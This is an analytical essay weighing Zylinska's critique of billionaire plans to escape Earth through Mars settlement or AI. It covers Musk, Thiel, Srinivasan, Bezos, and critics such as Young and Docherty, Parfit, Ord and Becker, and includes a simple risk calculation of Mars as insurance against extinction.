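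Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur, gave a milder version at an event for start-up founders in 2013. According to Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control*, he took the terms "voice" and "exit" from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Voice means changing a system from within, as voters do, and exit means leaving it. In a transcript, *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit Lyrics*, he proposes "an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology", and gives Thiel's ocean settlements and Musk's Mars colony as examples. He also says that people who sneer at the frontier "won't follow you out there".

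Srinivasan has an answer to the charge that exit abandons those who stay. He argued that "exit amplifies voice", because governments pay attention when people leave, and that others can copy whatever works in the new place. His father had left a poor India that he could not have changed in time by voting, and Srinivasan also mentioned refugees from pogroms and Nazism. A closed border would have trapped these people. Exit of this kind is the opposite of encystment, at least until the new society decides whom to let in. Srinivasan predicted that "your immigration policy is going to turn into your firewall", which suggests that the new society might also shut people out.

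### Mars and AI in one company

On 2 February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX had bought his AI company, xAI, so one company now pursues both of Zylinska's routes. Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing that the aim was "to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and to carry "the light of consciousness to the stars". SpaceX would launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. In the memo, which Telecompetitor quoted, Musk called this a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power, and said it would help to ensure "humanity's multi-planetary future". Condon and O'Brien (2026) connected the merger with his old hope of settling other planets in case of disaster on Earth.

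This language suits Zylinska's argument very well, but the business plan is less mystical. Musk expected space to become the cheapest place to run AI within two or three years, and he planned to use the income to pay for bases on the Moon and beyond. AI would therefore fund the journey, whereas in Zylinska's book the journey was a substitute for a failed upgrade. The memo, quoted by Scientific American, also argued that data centres on the ground could not meet demand "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment".

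Thiel had given a different account of Musk's hopes in a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, saying that Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a refuge from politics and AI. New Savanna (2025) reproduces his story of a conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. In Thiel's account, Musk called making humanity interplanetary the most important project in the world, and Hassabis replied that his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars. Musk "went quiet", and Thiel said the point took years to sink in.

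This is one investor's recollection of another man's thoughts, and the 2026 memo shows that Musk still wanted settlements beyond Earth. But Hassabis's reply shows a weakness in the idea of a fallback. A distant colony might survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus, which were Hawking's examples, but it gives no protection from a superintelligence that can build rockets.

AI has also advanced a lot since 2018. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, so the gap Zylinska describes between godlike promises and modest products has narrowed. Her account of the promises can be right even if they come true, but readers can no longer dismiss talk of superhuman AI as just a story.

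Her reading would be harder to defend if the leaders of an AI company proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with every developer having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, and said they would rather give up on superintelligence than lose control of it. People who expect a technology to save them don't usually offer to give it up. Zylinska could answer that the creators would still be presenting themselves as the people who keep everyone safe, and her 2019 remark does cover that. But if building a superintelligence and offering to do without one both count as a salvation story, readers can no longer learn much from the label about what AI companies intend. The label fits Musk's sentient sun and Thiel's refusal of death far better than it fits a proposal to stop.

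## Do the escape plans reproduce the problems they promise to solve?

Zylinska's most serious charge against the escape plans is that the people who leave would take the cause of the crisis with them. She makes it in scattered remarks, which fit together roughly like this:

1. The planetary crisis comes from a human subject who stands apart from nature and treats the world as "his possession and playground", and from an economy that depends on endless growth.
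2. Plans to leave the planet or upgrade the body keep both that subject and that economy.
3. A remedy that keeps the cause of a problem will reproduce the problem.
4. So the escape plans will reproduce the crisis, while a few people get a way out of it.

Zylinska calls the present economic model "both a product of and a motor for the Anthropocene". The few people in the last step are her "god class". She uses the phrase once, in quotation marks, and doesn't define it, but she seems to mean billionaires whose money might buy them a better body, immortality or a place on the ship. She adds that their companies increasingly do the work of states, and that everyone less successful will have to fit into the world they run. Roberts and Hogan make a similar connection in a peer-reviewed essay for boundary 2 online, which uses a series of bestselling Christian novels about the end of the world to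 discuss preppers, people who prepare for society to collapse. Unlike the people who escape in such novels, who are chosen by God, members of Zylinska's god class get in through capital.

Zylinska put this most plainly in 2019, when she told The Believer that Big Tech had failed to solve most current problems, "from racism and poverty through to climate change", and had "actively perpetuated them". Her claim concerns what companies have already done. Such a record is a good reason to distrust new promises from the same people, but it doesn't show that a settlement on Mars would have the same problems, and none of her examples in the interview concerns Mars.

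The argument also has weaknesses. Zylinska reports that some scholars date the Anthropocene to early farming, thousands of years before capitalism or Christianity, so the cause she names may have come too late to explain it. Keeping the cause of a problem also doesn't always reproduce the problem. For example, a lifeboat can work even if the company that built it caused the shipwreck. Zylinska needs evidence about what the settlers would do, and knowing who is paying for the trip provides only a little.

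Zylinska argues that the plans already do harm on Earth, that settlers would repeat colonial and economic patterns on Mars, and that the dream of escape draws effort away from repair. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Harm on Earth today

Young and Docherty (2024), in *An anticipatory regime of multiplanetary life*, examine how SpaceX's talk about Mars affects the present. An anticipatory regime is a set of ideas about the future that shapes what people think they can and should do now. They studied Musk's public statements, the design of the Starship rocket, computer-generated pictures of a Mars base, and two T-shirts from SpaceX's online shop. They looked at how this material creates fear and hope, which parts of history it draws on, and what it leaves out.

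The fear comes from the disasters Musk listed at a Mars Society convention in October 2020: nuclear war, a natural catastrophe such as a supervolcano or comet, and the possibility that humanity "might just self-extinguish". Young and Docherty reply that people could reduce these dangers on Earth by disarming, protecting the environment and sharing wealth more equally. Their reply works for war, but protecting the environment would not stop a comet.

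The hope comes from stories about explorers. In a 2014 speech at NASA, Robert Zubrin said that people remember 1492 for Columbus "sailing off to Nowhere", and have forgotten the peace treaties and popes of that year. Young and Docherty point out that people already lived in this "Nowhere". They also discuss the "Occupy Mars" T-shirt, arguing that SpaceX has borrowed the language of the 2011 Occupy protests against economic inequality for a plan to privatise a planet.

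They conclude that celebrating colonisation, even of an empty planet, makes it harder for people to face what colonisation did on Earth. This is a reasonable interpretation of the speeches and T-shirts they analysed, but they didn't study the people who saw them, so they can't show that anyone came to care less about reparations.

Rockets do more tangible harm. Young and Docherty cite the geographer Julie Klinger, who found that the world's spaceports follow "colonial geographies of extraction, sacrifice, and risk", because governments and companies build them where they can clear people away. They do not examine SpaceX's launch site in southern Texas, where the first flight of the full Starship rocket, in April 2023, broke up the concrete under the pad and threw debris onto nearby state park land. Musk has also suggested using Starship for journeys on Earth, such as Los Angeles to London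 in half an hour. These flights would be a new luxury for business travellers and would add to pollution.

Still, SpaceX would be launching rockets for satellite customers and NASA even if Musk had never mentioned Mars. The damage in Texas is a good reason to regulate the company, but it counts against the Mars plan only to the extent that SpaceX made Starship so big, and wants to fly it so often, because of Mars.

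### Would settlers repeat the old patterns on Mars?

Young and Docherty accept that taking over Mars would be "of a very different order" from European conquest. Because Mars has no inhabitants to dispossess, the settlers would be the people most at risk of mistreatment.

The best evidence for this worry is a clause in the 2021 terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. Customers agreed that Mars is "a free planet", that no government on Earth has authority over it, and that any disputes there would be settled through "self-governing principles". Young and Docherty treat the clause as a joke with a serious point. They observe that SpaceX gives exact figures for its rockets but leaves others to work out the settlement's laws and ethics.

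That gap matters more on Mars than on Earth. A company that owned the only ships and the air supply would have enormous power over its workers, who could hardly resign and leave. If no outside government had authority, they would also have nobody to appeal to. This looks more like a company town than a frontier, and it gives Zylinska's claim about economic patterns some support. But under the clause, the principles would be established "at the time of Martian settlement", so the settlers might choose a democracy. And the danger comes from one owner controlling what everyone needs to stay alive, so a company with no interest in conquest or heroism could abuse its workers just as badly.

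Zylinska's point about the separate, self-sufficient subject is harder to apply to Mars, because people in a sealed habitat could hardly forget how much they depended on each other and on other organisms.

The microbiologist Lynn Margulis and her son, the writer Dorion Sagan, drew a hopeful conclusion from that kind of dependence. The historian Caitlin Kossmann describes their argument in Whole Earth Redux's *Should We Stay or Should We Go?* (2025). Margulis helped develop the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth and its life as one self-regulating system. In 1987 she and Sagan argued that this system might one day reproduce by establishing itself on another planet. This would be "a victory for the biosphere", though not necessarily for humanity. A few humans with machines would not be enough, because a whole web of life would have to go with them. Kossmann mentions Biosphere 2, a sealed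 habitat built in Arizona in the early 1990s, whose occupants couldn't keep it going without outside help despite having brought many species with them.

Zylinska lists a book by Margulis and Sagan in her bibliography, and her view of life as a process spread across many organisms is close to theirs. So someone can share her view of the self and still want to leave the planet. They would have to take many microbes with them and think of themselves as one part of the life on board.

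Escape has also appealed to people with very little power. Young and Docherty mention Afrofuturist and feminist stories in which characters travel into space to escape racial and gender injustice. These travellers leave to avoid repeating the old patterns. They might still repeat them, but Zylinska's argument gives no reason to expect this, since they are neither the god class nor Man.

### Does the dream of escape slow down repair?

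Young and Docherty argue that SpaceX's vision distracts its audience from the "urgent necessity for collective action" on climate. They call this mechanism topical exclusion, in which directing attention to one subject keeps people ignorant of another. In *The Transhumanist Anthropocene*, Schütze and Latzer (2025) similarly link the spread of transhumanist thinking, with its wish to transcend the human body, to a "reduction of the perceived urgency of the climate crisis" and a growing reliance on technical remedies.

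If the claim is right, people who become enthusiastic about Mars should afterwards support climate policies less than similar people who don't. This could be tested, but Young and Docherty don't make the comparison. The effect could even be the opposite, since a person who worries about the end of civilisation may well want both a Mars colony and lower emissions.

The usual reply is that a society can afford to spend on both space and the climate. This is a good reply for private money, because investors who lost interest in rockets would probably not spend the money on flood defences instead. It is weaker for public money, which matters because SpaceX depends heavily on government contracts. Even then, critics would have to show that spending on space came out of the climate budget and not, say, the military one.

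Zylinska writes that Silicon Valley "has been relatively quiet on the Anthropocene and climate change front", but Musk, the best-known advocate of leaving the planet, was also selling a product meant to repair it. He had been talking about climate for years as the head of Tesla, and in a plan for the company that he published in 2006, he said its purpose was to speed up the move from fossil fuels to solar electricity. Zylinska introduces him as Tesla's founder in her chapter on Mars but doesn't mention this.

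She partly answers this in the rest of her sentence, where she says that Silicon Valley prefers to treat planetary issues as technical problems. An electric car fits this description because it replaces the engine but doesn't change the traffic, the roads or the habit of driving. Young and Docherty say much the same about Musk's tunnelling firm, the Boring Company, which tries to relieve congestion with more space for private cars instead of better public transport. But electric cars do reduce emissions in most places, and Zylinska's argument doesn't allow for a technofix that leaves the economy as it was and still fixes something.

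Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, is a different kind of counterexample. He wants to move heavy industry into space so that the Earth can recover. According to Whole Earth Redux, his plans come directly from the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who proposed in 1975 that people live in huge rotating cylinders. O'Neill thought this would "spare our threatened planet and permit its recovery". Because the plan is meant to protect the Earth, it would be unfair to describe it as abandoning the planet.

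But the plan keeps the growth economy. O'Neill promised colonists an ever-rising income and "a continuation rather than the arrest of the industrial revolution". Zylinska would expect this, but she usually objects to growth because it uses up a finite planet, and O'Neill designed his colonies to get around that limit with sunlight and material from the Moon. She could make a stronger objection by pointing to the timetable. O'Neill said that the first colony could be in place before 1990, but factories and their pollution are still on Earth. People can use a promise to move industry later as a reason not to clean it up now, although critics would again have to show that anyone has done so.

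### Insurance or escape?

Musk answered the charge of escape in a November 2018 interview for the documentary series *Axios on HBO*. The Irish News' *Elon Musk says there's a 70% chance he will move to Mars* (2018) reported that he dismissed the idea of an "escape hatch for rich people", an image Zylinska had used in her book that year. According to GeekWire, he said that settlers would have a good chance of dying on the way, would then be "working nonstop to build the base", and might not be able to come home. He compared the invitation to Ernest Shackleton's newspaper advertisement for his Antarctic expedition.

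This is a strong answer for the early years. A rich person who only wanted to be safe would do better to buy a farm in New Zealand. The answer is less convincing for the later city, which Musk has promised will be a pleasant place to live. His comparison also supports Zylinska's other criticism, because the Shackleton advertisement, which is probably a legend, supposedly began "Men Wanted for Hazardous Journey". Musk answered the charge of escapism by making the plan sound more heroic.

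Musk's main justification is insurance. A second settlement would keep humanity going if a catastrophe destroyed the first, and nobody has to give up on the Earth to build it, just as people who insure a house don't move out. SpaceX makes the same case in its share prospectus.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best reason to care about such insurance. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace with a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because extinction would also prevent all the generations who might have lived later. In *On What Matters*, he hoped that our descendants could spread through the galaxy if they needed to, but only after humanity had survived the dangers of the next few centuries. Parfit's argument therefore supports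 looking after the Earth first at least as much as it supports leaving early.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that spreading to Mars does little to protect humanity from a danger that would reach both planets. Hassabis made much the same point in his reply to Musk about AI.

A Martian settlement's value as insurance against extinction depends on whether it can survive without Earth. Let *c* be the chance of a disaster that kills everyone on both planets, and *d* the chance of one that kills everyone on Earth but doesn't touch Mars. Let *m* be the chance that the settlement then dies anyway because supplies have stopped. The chance of extinction is *c* + *d* without Mars and *c* + *dm* with it. Suppose that *c* and *d* are both 1 per cent. A settlement with an even chance of surviving alone reduces the total risk from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and one certain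 to survive reduces it to 1 per cent. If the settlement can't survive without Earth, *m* is 1 and the risk stays at 2 per cent.

Even if a settlement worked as insurance, the eight billion people on Earth would still die, and the benefit would go to the settlers and their descendants. Whole Earth Redux asks "Whose life is being 'insured'", which is also the right question for Zylinska's argument. Someone who values the survival of the species can answer that the insurance is for humanity. But that doesn't settle who should get the places, and if wealth decides, the settlement is both insurance for the species and an escape for the god class.

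### Adam Becker's objection that it can't work

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist whose book *More Everything Forever* appeared in 2025, attacks the insurance argument on other grounds. In an interview with Duran, *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, he says that Mars has too little gravity, too much radiation, no breathable air and poisonous soil. He argues that even the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs left the Earth more habitable than Mars has ever been. Some mammals survived the day of the impact, but none could last more than a few minutes on Mars without protection. Asteroids also hit Mars more often than they hit the Earth.

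Becker thinks Musk's million people would be far too few. Living on Mars requires advanced industry, and he estimates that an independent economy with such industry needs between 500 million and a billion people. Nobody knows whether a woman could carry a healthy pregnancy to term in Martian gravity, which is about a third of Earth's. If not, pregnant women might have to spend nine months in a giant centrifuge, and children might need one for years. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX's Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* raises the same problem and calls human reproduction on Mars an "untested assumption".

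Becker's comparison with the dinosaurs is a strong reply to those who would settle Mars in case an asteroid hits Earth, because any shelter that works on Mars would work better and more cheaply here. It is a weaker reply to fears of war or an engineered virus, since the months of travel between the planets would be useful as a quarantine. His population estimate assumes an economy like today's, so capable robots might lower it greatly. The doubt about pregnancy on Mars is harder to answer, because a settlement without children can't outlast its founders unless new people keep arriving.

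Becker's objection is independent of Zylinska's, because he would be right about the soil whoever planned the colony, and she could still object to a colony that worked perfectly. The two arguments are also in some tension. If Becker is right, the god class has nowhere to escape to, and no society will exist on Mars to repeat colonial patterns. But the worry about wasted effort then becomes more serious, because people would be spending money and talent on insurance that could never protect anyone.

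### What would Zylinska do about an asteroid or a pandemic?

Zylinska's argument that escape plans reproduce the problems they promise to solve applies to only some of the disasters on Musk's list. Nuclear war comes from human politics, so settlers who took those politics to Mars could start another one there. Comets and supervolcanoes have nothing to do with Man or with economic growth, and settlers can't carry their causes with them, so the argument doesn't work for these dangers.

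The feminist counterapocalypse has more to offer in a pandemic. Zylinska doesn't assume that people can live peacefully with microbes, and she quotes Tsing's warning that "once we include pests and diseases, we can't hope for harmony". Her idea that everyone is vulnerable, but not equally, raises practical questions about who gets protection first. Young and Docherty note that during Covid-19 the richer countries' race to vaccinate was largely to the detriment of poorer ones. An ethics of shared vulnerability gives clear grounds for objecting to that. It doesn't explain how to make a vaccine, but Zylinska isn't against technology and could support a vaccine that reached everybody.

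In *Anthropocene Hubris*, Stephanie Wakefield criticises writers who respond to the Anthropocene by imagining a new "we" embracing a precarious life among the ruins. She calls this a conservative move that amounts to "abdicating human agency" and radical challenges to the social order. She doesn't name Zylinska in this passage, and Zylinska insists that accepting precarity is not resignation. But the criticism fairly applies to Zylinska's book, which proposes "good-enough" worlds and says very little about how to build or defend one.

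The threat of an asteroid impact makes the gap in Zylinska's argument obvious, because changing how people understand their relations with fungi will not deflect an asteroid. She could fill the gap without giving up her principles by supporting asteroid defence. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. A working defence of this kind would use rockets and advanced engineering to protect everyone on Earth, including people who could never afford a ticket to Mars.
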